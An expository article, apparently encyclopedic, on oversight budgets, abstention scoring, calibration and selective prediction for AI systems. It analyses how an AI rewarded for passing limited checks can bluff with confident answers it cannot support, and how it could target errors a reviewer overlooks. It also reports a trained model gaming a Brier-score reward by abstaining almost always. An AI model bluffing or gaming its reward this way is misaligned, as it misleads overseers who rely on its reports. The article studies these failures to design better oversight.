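# Rewarding AI systems for saying that a question is too costly to check

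## What an oversight budget is and how a question can exceed it

An oversight budget is the limited time, money and computation that people who train or use an AI system can spend on checking one of its answers or actions. Some questions take more than that to check, and on them a system rewarded for convincing its overseer has a reason to bluff by giving a confident answer without grounds for it. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety have proposed scoring rules, training rewards, debate formats and audits under which the system would do better by reporting that checking the question would exceed the budget.

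Suppose a software engineer has one hour to review a 4,000-line code change that an AI system wrote, or nine tenths of a second per line. That hour is her oversight budget. To decide whether the change does what the task asked and whether it opens a security hole, she needs to understand the surrounding code, the tests the AI added and the purpose of the change, which she cannot do in an hour. If she asks the AI whether the change is safe, it can say yes, say no and point to the flaw, or say that she cannot establish the answer in an hour. The last reply is an over-budget report. A question is over-budget when the overseer cannot confirm or refute its answer within the oversight budget, whether or not the AI knows the answer.

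Many reviewers are already short of time. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, found from 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large software company that AI-assisted authoring had added to reviewers' load, partly through the number and size of the changes. Reviewers who used AI to review did not report less difficulty keeping up. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the code that regular contributors submitted grew by a median of 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% on the rest. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 50.2% of the changes that AI agents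 submitted drew no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human ones. Comment counts are a rough proxy for how carefully people review, since a careful reviewer may leave no comments on a clean change.

Mathematicians face a similar constraint. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) protest OpenAI's release of 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, which they expect to overwhelm limited human attention. Their complaint is more about understanding than correctness. If a proof is written in a form that a program can check, confirming it takes very little human time, so the question of whether the theorem holds is within budget even if nobody reads the proof.

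### Too expensive to check, or impossible to check

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set out the idea of a budget per action in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024). Scalable oversight is the search for ways of judging an AI's actions that keep working when the AI is very capable. People could understand any one of an AI's actions by investigating it for long enough, but AIs take too many actions for people to do that for all of them. So whoever runs the system has to settle on an amount of human labour per action, which determines how subtle a problem the overseers can catch. Shlegeris thinks this case is more central than the one writers on the subject tend to picture, in which actions have properties too subtle for any human to understand.

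If a team has B hours of reviewing time for N actions, its budget per action is b = B/N. Let c(q) be the reviewing time needed for the quickest available check that would confirm or refute the answer to a question q. The question is over-budget when c(q) > b. Both b and c(q) can change. A team with 400 reviewer-hours and 400 changes a week has one hour per change. If the volume of code grows by the 183% that Bodkin and colleagues measured and the reviewing hours stay the same, the budget falls to about 21 minutes. If the team instead reviews only one in ten of the original 400 changes, it has ten hours for each. The AI can lower c(q) by attaching a certificate, which is evidence that a checker can test quickly, such as an input that makes the program crash.

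Shlegeris distinguishes actions that overseers cannot afford to check from actions they could not check at any price. The distinction disappears for a subtle enough action, because checking it would take more than the AI project's entire budget. He still expects the distinction to matter in practice, since no project will budget anywhere near that much for each action. If a system is not much smarter than people, an investigation that used all the project's funds would probably expose a dangerous action, but an hour's review might well miss it. No experiment supports this judgement about plausible systems, and it gets weaker as systems become smarter relative to their overseers.

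Developers also have some choice over the budget per action. Shlegeris notes that if large models turn out to learn well from few examples, developers may do best with far fewer and far more expensive labels (the rewards or preferences that checking produces). More money does not fix every shortage, because an affordable check can still come too late, for instance when an agent has to sit idle until someone approves its next step.

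*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines related terms for AI research as a whole. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research process needs, oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, and the oversight gap is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. An oversight budget is the portion of that capacity, in hours and money, allotted to a single answer. Capacity also includes expertise, and a company may choose not to use all of its capacity.

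### Four situations that call for a non-answer

An abstention is any response in which the AI says it is not giving an answer, such as "I don't know." Abstaining may be right because the question has no determinate answer or lacks needed information, no algorithm decides all questions of its kind, the AI cannot work out the answer, or the AI knows the answer but cannot demonstrate it to the overseer within the budget. The reviewer's best next step depends on the reason.

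"Is the change fast enough?" has no answer if nobody specified a speed. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 169 tasks that each pair a closed packet of documents with a question asking for a conclusion the documents do not support. Some packets lack the evidence, and others contain credible sources that contradict each other. Some questions rest on a false premise or ask for a complete list of something without clear bounds. More time checking would not help with any of these, because the reviewer has to find the missing information or ask a better question.

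An AI's own ignorance is different, because the answer exists and some known method might find it. To learn whether any input crashes the new code, the AI might have to try more inputs than it has computation for. "I don't know" is then true, but a longer run or a stronger model may find the answer.

### What "undecidable" means

The word "undecidable" applies to classes of questions, though people often use it for single questions. A decision problem is a family of yes-or-no questions, usually an infinite one, and it is undecidable if no single algorithm answers every question in the family correctly. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops.

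Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm solves the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually halt on a given input. If a program H always answered correctly, someone could write a program D that reads the text of a program, uses H to check whether that program halts when it receives its own text as input, and does the opposite. D loops forever if H answers "halts" and stops if H answers "runs forever". When D receives its own text, either answer from H is wrong, so no such H can exist.

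Particular cases may still be trivial. A program that only prints one word halts, and one that repeats an instruction for as long as 1 equals 1 does not. Any single yes-or-no question with a definite answer even has a correct algorithm, either "print yes" or "print no", though nobody may know which. The reviewer's question of whether a program will ever leak a password is similar. By Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, no algorithm can answer it for every program, but engineers do answer it for particular programs. An AI that declined to assess the 4,000 lines because program safety is undecidable would therefore be giving a bad reason.

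With a step limit, the question becomes whether a program halts within N steps, which is decidable because anyone can run it for N steps and look. If it stops, that also answers the original question of whether it ever halts. If it is still running, the observer can honestly report only that the question is "not settled within N steps", which is a much weaker claim than "runs forever".

The Busy Beaver problem concerns Turing machines, simple model computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a small table of states. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a two-symbol machine with n states can take if it starts on a blank tape and eventually halts. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues explain in *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) that BB(n) would serve as a universal step limit, because any such machine that runs longer will never stop. For that reason, no algorithm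 can compute BB(n) for every n.

Some individual values can still be proved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) shows that BB(5) is 47,176,870, with a computer-checked proof that decides whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Before the proof, a five-state machine still running after that many steps might have been about to halt, but with the theorem, the same run shows that it never will. Running the machines would not have been enough to establish this value. One of them settles into a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, so the collaboration had to prove by a separate argument that it never halts.

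BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still lists the next value as unsolved, and Dos Santos and colleagues counted 1,094 unsettled six-state machines in August 2026. One of them, Antihydra, follows a rule that fits in a few lines. It keeps a counter, initially 0, and a number, initially 4. Each round multiplies the number by 1.5, adds 2 and rounds down. If the number was even, the counter goes up by two, and if it was odd, the counter goes down by one. The machine halts if it meets an odd number while the counter is at 0. The run begins (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36). If even and odd numbers turn up about equally often, the counter drifts upwards and the machine runs forever, but nobody has proved that they do. A person or an AI could be very confident about Antihydra and still have no proof that a checker would accept. The mathematician John Conway proved that a class of similar problems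 is undecidable, but Dos Santos and colleagues point out that this does not rule out a proof for any particular machine.

### When the AI knows and cannot show it

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay on the theory of AI oversight, gives a formal model of an AI that knows more than its judge. The model has two oracles, black boxes that answer a query in one step. One stands for human judgement and the other for the shortcuts an AI has learned in training. Either can return "I don't know", and on some queries only the human oracle does. The essay assumes that someone could always break the AI's answer down into steps small enough for a human to judge, but there may be too many steps to check. If the human-readable version of a computation needs the square of the number of steps the AI needs, 10,000 steps become 100 million, and a reviewer who checked one per second would need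 more than three years of nonstop work. The AI may also lack the computation to write out all the steps.

The same essay gives an example from law. Robert Moses, who held no elected office, drafted New York statutes in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, and legislators passed them without noticing. An AI might draft a law and know that it contains no such phrase, but have no quick way to show this, because lawyers would have to read the entire text to be sure.

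Oversight creates only the situation in which the AI knows the answer but cannot show the reviewer that it is right. Unanswerable questions, undecidable problems such as the halting problem, and an AI's lack of computation are obstacles even when nobody is checking. An AI's inability to show what it knows matters only when somebody else has to accept the answer, and how much it matters depends on that person's resources. A reviewer given 40 hours may be able to check the answer, even though the AI has learned nothing new.

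If an AI knows the answer to a question but the overseer lacks the means to check it, "I don't know" would be a false report. An overseer who believed it would look for a stronger model or more computation, when she needs more reviewing time or a better form of evidence. The accurate report is that the question is over-budget. This can also be true when the AI doesn't know the answer, because it describes only the overseer's means.

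### Calibration, reward and debate

Calibration is agreement between a system's confidence and how often it is right. If a calibrated system assigns 80% confidence to each of a hundred code changes, it is right about roughly eighty of them. Calibration lets a system judge when its confidence is too low for answering to be worthwhile, but it does not give anyone else the evidence for its answers. A system can be 99% confident, and right 99% of the time, on questions its overseer has no means of checking.

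Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR, trains a model on tasks that a program can grade. The program runs tests on the model's answer or compares it with a known solution, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. Many important tasks have no such grader. For those, as Qin and colleagues describe, developers increasingly use rubrics (lists of criteria that a second model applies to the answer), and models now write many of the rubrics.

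Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of answers to the same question. In its simplest form, it scores answer i as its reward r_i minus the group's mean reward; many versions also divide by the standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of answers with above-average rewards and lowers the probability of those with below-average rewards.

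*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as an oversight method for tasks too complicated for a human to judge directly. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the hope is that competition will reduce the work of checking. In a basic version, one debater writes out a long computation, the other points to a single step as wrong, and the judge examines only that step. This works as long as the honest debater can find the faulty step, but an obfuscated argument prevents the debater from finding it.

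### Why a bluff can pay

Suppose one of the 4,000 lines contains a security flaw, and the reviewer has time to read 200 lines chosen at random. She has a 5% chance of reading the flawed line. If the AI earns 1 point when she accepts its answer and nothing otherwise, a confident but false "the change is safe" earns 0.95 points on average, while reporting that the question is over budget earns 0. Because the reward depends only on what the check finds, a bluff that passes the check earns as much as a true answer. A penalty for errors applies only to the errors she catches.

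Rubrics can produce the same result without a spot check. In one of Qin and colleagues' examples, the documents contained no basis for the requested figure. A model-written rubric gave full marks to an invented figure and far fewer to an answer that explained why the documents didn't support one. They chose the example to illustrate the failure. On their main test set, the failure occurred in a minority of tasks for every rubric-writing model, and the measured rate changed considerably when they changed how they verified the answers.

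*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines GRPO training in which a model can earn one reward for a certificate that passes a check and another for a verdict that nobody checks. Once the early effects of a run have faded, its direction depends mainly on whether the reward for a certificate, multiplied by the model's success rate at producing one, exceeds the reward for an unchecked verdict. If a certificate earns 1 and the model succeeds in one of every three attempts, attempting a certificate earns about 0.33 on average, which is less than an unchecked verdict that earns 0.4.

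The reviewer's case is even worse because the honest report earns no reward. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to her question, seven of them "safe" and one an over-budget report, and her spot checks pass six of the seven. The average reward is 0.75. Relative to that average, each bluff that passed scores +0.25, while the bluff she caught and the honest report both score −0.75.

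## How scoring can make abstaining worthwhile

Under the code reviewer's scoring, a bluff earned more points than an honest report, whatever the AI believed. The obvious change is to penalize errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses λ points, where λ (lambda) is the error penalty. Suppose also, for now, that the reviewer catches every error.

Let p be the AI's probability that its best answer is correct. Answering earns, on average,

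p − λ(1 − p).

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better when p − λ(1 − p) > 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + λ) > λ, which means that p has to exceed

t = λ/(1 + λ).

This t is the confidence threshold. Below it the AI does better to abstain, and exactly at it the two choices pay the same. For an AI that is 60% sure of its answer:

| Error penalty λ | Threshold t | Average score for answering at p = 0.6 | Better choice |
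|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |

The switch comes at λ = p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 here.

An evaluator who wants to avoid negative scores can instead give 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Answering then earns p on average and abstaining earns t, so the threshold is the same. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the earlier scores. At t = 0.75, the scores 1, 0.75 and 0 become 0.25, 0 and −0.75 after the subtraction, and 1, 0 and −3 after the division. Neither step changes which choice has the higher average score. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the scores from after the subtraction, 1 − t, 0 and −t, so answering earns p − t on average.

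The versions differ in scale. At t = 0.9, the gaps between scores are ten times smaller in the version that awards t for abstaining than in the one that deducts 9 for an error. Dividing by the group's standard deviation in GRPO removes this difference, but if the trainer only subtracts the mean, the smaller gaps produce smaller updates.

### Exams and Chow's reject rule

Examiners penalized wrong answers long before language models existed. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, describes the usual formula, R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of choices per question. On a four-choice test, λ is 1/3 and t is 1/4, which is the chance that a blind guess is right. The penalty only cancels the average gain from blind guessing, so a student who can rule out one option has a 1/3 chance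 of being right and should still guess. Over 15 such questions she can expect 5 right and 10 wrong, for a gain of 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ points.

Even when a penalty for wrong answers sets the right threshold for answering, test-takers may act on a different one. For years the instructions on these tests told students not to guess when unsure. The psychometrician Frederick Davis objected in 1967 that students who ignored this instruction were likely to outscore equally able students who followed it. Later instructions encouraged students to guess after eliminating an option, but some still didn't, out of timidity or because they wrongly thought that guessing would lower their marks. In several studies, students who went back to questions they had skipped did better than chance. Frary also reports that research had found no consistent benefit from formula scoring.

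For machines, the standard reference is C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Chow worked out when a pattern recognition system should reject an input instead of assigning it to a class. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the system should reject an input when its most probable class has a probability below 1 − c, which is the same threshold with t = 1 − c. Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. For instance, when t rises from 0.80 to 0.81, the system would have misclassified about a fifth of the inputs it newly rejects.

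The system doesn't need an exact probability to follow Chow's rule, but it must correctly determine whether the probability is above the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with c = 0.2 the threshold is 0.8, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class as a partial remedy.

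### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give credit for correct answers and nothing for anything else, which is the case λ = 0, with a threshold of 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this grading helps explain why models keep making confident false statements, known as hallucinations. Nature published the argument the following year as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

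Suppose a grader scores every response 1 or 0, gives every abstention 0, and would give 1 to at least one answer. The AI doesn't know which answer that is, but it can narrow the possibilities to a finite list of n. The probabilities that the grader would accept each of them add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability of 1/n or more. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining always scores 0, and even a bad guess can't score lower than that.

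A model that doesn't know someone's birthday can still guess a date and be right one time in 365. Under right-or-wrong grading, guessing earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer loses one point (λ = 1), the average score for guessing falls to about −0.995.

In the Nature article's comparison of two OpenAI models, a small penalty for wrong answers reverses their ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the other 63.2%. By accuracy o4-mini is the better model, but any penalty above about 0.08 puts GPT-5-mini ahead. At λ = 1, o4-mini averages −0.56 points per question and GPT-5-mini averages −0.05. (A model that always abstained would beat both at λ = 1.) When the models were told that guessing carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini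 nearly stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini, so its lower accuracy on the ordinary test had come from abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in June 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), the hardest problems in the MATH competition set, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields) and SWE-bench, which scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a broken software patch. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. The scale suggests 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors and 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, so an honest abstention could still score lower than a flawed answer.

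Ten benchmarks are a small sample, though OpenAI and Google both published results on several of them. The audit is good evidence of what developers had reason to optimise in mid-2025. It doesn't show how much of any model's guessing came from that incentive, because the article doesn't compare models trained under the two kinds of scoring.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which puts the scoring of errors and abstentions in the prompt. For example, a correct answer might earn 1 point, an error lose 3 and "I don't know" earn 0. An equivalent rule gives 75% credit for abstaining and none for an error. They suggest confidence thresholds such as 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. When errors carry no penalty (λ = 0), the prompt would tell the model to make its best guess.

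Error penalties were already familiar in research on hallucination, but evaluators mostly applied them without telling the model beforehand. A model then has to guess how large the penalty is. A cautious model scores best if the penalty is 9 and a bold one if it is 0.1, and no model can be best under both unless it is always right. If the question states t, answering only when p exceeds t is the best policy at every threshold. The preprint calls this behavioural calibration, and an evaluator can test for it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence. The thresholds can even be arbitrary, since every model is given the same rule.

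The second part of the proposal is to add these rubrics to the main benchmarks. Even a specialised hallucination test that rewards honesty perfectly can have little effect if developers choose their models by accuracy on SWE-bench.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) explains that to follow a stated threshold t, a model must be able to abstain, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with t. If such a model's beliefs don't shift with the threshold, the share of questions it answers can't rise as t rises, and it can't decline a question at t = 0.5 but answer it at t = 0.9. These two conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since a model that abstains on everything meets both. In the Nature article's trial with four frontier models, abstention rose with the stated threshold in all cases but one, though a rise alone doesn't establish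 that the models applied the rule.

Open rubrics also make tests less realistic, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. People rarely attach a confidence threshold to their questions, so in ordinary use a model has to estimate for itself how bad a mistake would be. A test that states its scoring rule doesn't measure this ability.

### Questions that need too much computation

The 2025 preprint also deals with questions whose answers are too hard to compute. In its example, someone encrypts a random message with a secret key, and the prompt asks for the decryption. A language model without the key learns from text that always gives the true message, although "I don't know" also counts as a valid reply.

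Let M be the number of possible messages, and let β measure how much better than chance the model's own probabilities can separate true decryptions from false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model gives wrong decryptions with a probability of at least

1 − β − 2/(M − 1) − δ,

where δ measures how far the model departs from a weak form of calibration to its training text. With a million messages, β = 0.01 and δ = 0, that is about 99%. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, and the formula allows for it. Such a model has δ = 1, because the training text always contains an answer and the model never gives one.

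This result applies to models that imitate text, before any further training on rewards, which is when the error penalty λ is introduced. A blind guess at the message is right with probability 1/M, so abstaining is better than guessing whenever λ is above 1/(M − 1), roughly one millionth here. A scoring rule can therefore easily make abstaining worthwhile when a computation is too hard, provided the AI recognises that it can't do the computation and somebody can recognise a wrong answer. The holder of the key can do so immediately, even when the AI has no way to work out the message.

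### Paying for a stated probability

An evaluator can ask the AI for an answer and a probability that it is correct, instead of making it choose between answering and abstaining, and reward the probability for its accuracy. The reward then has to favor reporting that probability honestly. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting what she actually believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

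The best-known example is the Brier score. Let Y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let q be the stated probability. As the teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) defines it, the score is the squared error (Y − q)². Lower is better, so the reward is −(Y − q)². If the AI's real probability is p, its expected reward is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q, and the term −(q − p)² reaches its maximum, zero, only at q = p.

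When the loss is squared, an AI that is 60% sure loses 0.24 on average if it says 60%, 0.33 if it says 90% and 0.40 if it says 100%. If the loss were just the distance between Y and q, the same AI would lose 0.48 on average by saying 60% and only 0.40 by saying 100%, so it would do better to overstate its confidence.

The overseer learns more from a stated probability than from the AI's choice to answer or abstain. At t = 0.75, that choice shows her only whether the AI puts its chance of being right above 75%. If the AI answers at 0.5 and abstains at 0.75, she knows that p is above 0.5 and no higher than 0.75. If it states a probability of 0.6, she has the exact figure, and people with different costs can each apply their own threshold to it. This works only if they take the figure into account. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues remark that withholding a doubtful answer may be safer when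 users disregard low-confidence warnings.

The methods are closely related mathematically. Moon notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores, as the Brier score shows. Suppose the AI states a probability q that its answer is correct, and a program then picks t at random between 0 and 1. If q is above t, the program submits the answer and scores it 1 − t if correct and −t if wrong. If q is below t, the program abstains and scores 0. Averaged over all values of t, a correct answer scores q − q²/2 and a wrong one scores −q²/2. Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − q)² and −q², which equal 1 minus the Brier score for a correct answer and 0 minus the Brier score for a wrong one.

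Without the extra point for correctness, an AI that chooses both its answer and its stated probability can do better by giving a worse answer. Under the Brier score alone, an AI that honestly reports its probability p of being right expects to lose p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0 for one that is sure to be wrong. It could therefore get a perfect score by giving a deliberately false answer and stating a probability of 0%. With the extra point, an honest AI's expected score is p − p(1 − p) = p², which increases with p, so the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected score.

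*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports results that look like this kind of failure. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model trained with a reward labelled "Brier Score" abstained on about 94% of questions and had a nearly perfect Brier score. Accuracy under that reward was 0.55%, compared with 63% to 68% under three other reward schemes.

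### Matching the penalty to real costs

Everything so far takes λ as given, but an evaluator has to choose a value for it. In principle, λ is the harm from a wrong answer divided by the benefit from a correct one, both compared with an abstention. Suppose that merging a sound code change today is worth $500 more than waiting for a full review, and that merging a flawed one costs $50,000. Then λ = 100 and t is about 0.99. If the evaluator trains the AI with λ = 3 instead, the AI will vouch for changes that it considers 80% likely to be safe. Merging these changes loses an average of $9,600 each (0.8 × $500 − 0.2 × $50,000 = −$9,600).

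If the penalty is too high, the model withholds correct answers that people could have used. The right penalty also varies from question to question. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a wrong capacity limit for a lift, and note that overstating the limit is worse than a small mistake in helping a student. A single λ gives all these errors the same penalty. As the article describes it, OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is compatible with any positive λ.

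The AI also needs an accurate estimate of p. If it estimates a 90% chance of being right when the true chance is 60%, it will answer at λ = 3 and lose 0.6 points on average each time. The penalty gives it an incentive to improve its estimate, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* stresses that this incentive does not guarantee an accurate estimate.

### When the check misses errors

The assumption that the reviewer catches every error is the one that fails on over-budget questions. Let d be the share of wrong answers that her check catches, and suppose that an error she misses earns 1 point, like a correct answer. Answering then earns, on average,

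p + (1 − p)(1 − d) − λd(1 − p) = 1 − d(1 + λ)(1 − p).

The expected score for answering is positive when p is above 1 − 1/[d(1 + λ)]. When d = 1, this threshold is the usual λ/(1 + λ). A weaker check (d < 1) lowers the threshold, so an evaluator who wants to keep it at 0.75 has to raise the penalty λ to 4/d − 1.

| Share of errors caught | Actual threshold at λ = 3 | λ needed for a threshold of 0.75 |
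|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 | 3 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 7 |
| 25% | 0 | 15 |
| 5% | None: answering always pays | 79 |

At λ = 3, an AI that is 60% sure of its answer should abstain if the reviewer catches every error. If she catches half of the errors, answering earns it 0.2 on average. The last row is her spot check of the 4,000 lines, where even an AI that is certain its answer is wrong earns 0.8 on average by giving it.

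Raising the penalty to 79 would fix the incentive, but only if the reviewer knows how often she misses errors. If her real catch rate is 1%, bluffing still always scores better on average than abstaining at λ = 79. Her catch rate is hard to measure because missed errors go unnoticed, and it probably varies from error to error. An AI that can tell which mistakes she tends to overlook could bluff on those and abstain on the rest. Automated grading has the same weakness. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language models acting as judges sometimes accept long, incorrect answers, even in mathematics.

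The problem comes from giving full marks to unconfirmed answers. Suppose the reviewer instead picks one answer in twenty at random, checks it conclusively, and gives the other nineteen 0 points whatever they contain. Every average score shrinks to a twentieth of what it was, and the threshold stays at λ/(1 + λ). But she now needs enough time to check each selected answer conclusively, and sampling doesn't help with a question that would take longer than even this larger allowance.

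Even with perfect checking, an error penalty also doesn't reward the AI for saying that a question is over budget. Whether the AI should answer depends on how likely its answer is to be right. An AI that is 99% sure that the 4,000 lines are safe should say so at any λ below 99, whether or not the reviewer can confirm it. If it abstains, it earns 0 for either "I don't know" or "you cannot check this in an hour", so the score gives it no reason to tell her which is true.

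## Selective prediction: choosing which questions to answer

A developer can also leave the AI as it is and add a second component that decides which of its answers to release, whereas scoring rules try to change what the AI chooses to do. Selective prediction pairs a predictor f, which answers every question x, with a selection function g. If g(x) = 1, the system releases f(x), and if g(x) = 0, it outputs "don't know". Usually g compares a confidence score with a threshold, as Chow's rule does, although the score need not be a probability.

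In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) analysed how many questions such a system must leave unanswered to become more accurate. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, which is the average of g(x). Selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

Suppose an AI answers ten questions, six of them correctly, and gives a confidence for each answer. Each row of the table shows the result if the AI releases the answer in that row and every answer above it.

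| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Errors released | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Correct | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | Correct | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.93 | Wrong | 30% | 1 | 33% |
| 0.90 | Correct | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.85 | Correct | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.80 | Correct | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.70 | Wrong | 70% | 2 | 29% |
| 0.60 | Correct | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.50 | Wrong | 90% | 3 | 33% |
| 0.40 | Wrong | 100% | 4 | 40% |

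Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. The curve ends at a risk of 40% whatever the scores are, because at full coverage the system releases all four errors. A perfect ranking would put the six correct answers first and keep the risk at zero up to 60% coverage. Here a wrong answer ranks third, so the error rate is higher when the system releases three answers than when it releases six, which shows that a stricter threshold doesn't always make the released answers more reliable.

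The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all ten confidences would leave it unchanged. These confidences average 76%, although only 60% of the answers are right. A developer can tolerate that overconfidence when reading a threshold off the curve, but not when setting the threshold to 0.75 because λ = 3, since that calculation assumes the scores are real probabilities.

### Picking a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

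The table's result for a threshold of 0.80, one error in six answers, is very weak evidence of a low error rate. If the true error rate at that threshold were 58%, a developer would still see at most one error in six about 5% of the time. The usual remedy is an upper confidence bound, the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with the results on a held-out set of questions. For n released answers without an error, the bound b at 95% confidence solves (1 − b)^n = 0.05. With no errors, it takes 59 answers to get b below 5%.

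Trying several thresholds weakens the evidence further, because each one is another chance to pass by luck. The algorithm in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) sorts m held-out examples by confidence and searches for a permissive threshold by repeatedly halving the range. To account for the repeated tries, it divides the permitted probability of failure, δ, among the roughly log₂(m) thresholds it tests. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to an image classifier that was right 93.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. With about 5,000 held-out images, a target error rate of 1% and δ = 0.001, the system answered 78.6% of fresh test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

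Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use the same idea for language models. The developer fixes K thresholds in advance, tests each at δ/K, and keeps the most permissive one that passes. With ten thresholds, the 59 correct answers become 104. If no threshold passes, the procedure returns "risk level unattainable", either because the confidence score is too poor or because the held-out set is too small. (The algorithm as printed instead tests every observed score at the full δ, which the paper's theorem does not cover.)

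Conformal prediction, a related method, returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Conformal risk control extends this to other kinds of loss, provided that the loss moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. Selective risk can move in both directions, and in the table it rises from 17% to 29% and then falls to 25%. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample to one published method, which picks the most permissive threshold that passes on held-out data. The method exceeded its error target even though the questions were drawn independently from one distribution. The paper's replacement starts from a threshold with a certified safety margin and loosens it by a limited number of steps, which gains little when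 the margin is small.

The two methods also give different guarantees. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for the particular threshold a developer ends up with. Wang and colleagues control only the average over many repetitions of the whole calibration, so a single calibrated threshold can exceed their target.

These guarantees all assume that future questions come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and that the model and its sampling settings stay fixed. Retraining the model or giving it a new kind of task voids them. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, a 2026 paper that also tunes its thresholds on held-out data, explicitly makes no claim of validity under such shifts. Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantees apply only to the average, so a system with a 1% error rate could make all its errors on security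 questions.

Someone also has to know the right answers to the held-out questions. If settling one question about a code change takes 40 hours, confirming 59 answers takes 2,360 hours. A company might do this work once and use the result for thousands of later answers. If its reviewers instead label only questions they can settle in an hour, the guarantee covers only questions of that kind, which excludes the over-budget ones.

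### Where the confidence score comes from

A system can meet its error target and still answer almost nothing if its scores rank answers badly. Researchers often measure the ranking by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The ten-question table contains 24 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 0.79, compared with 0.5 for random scores.

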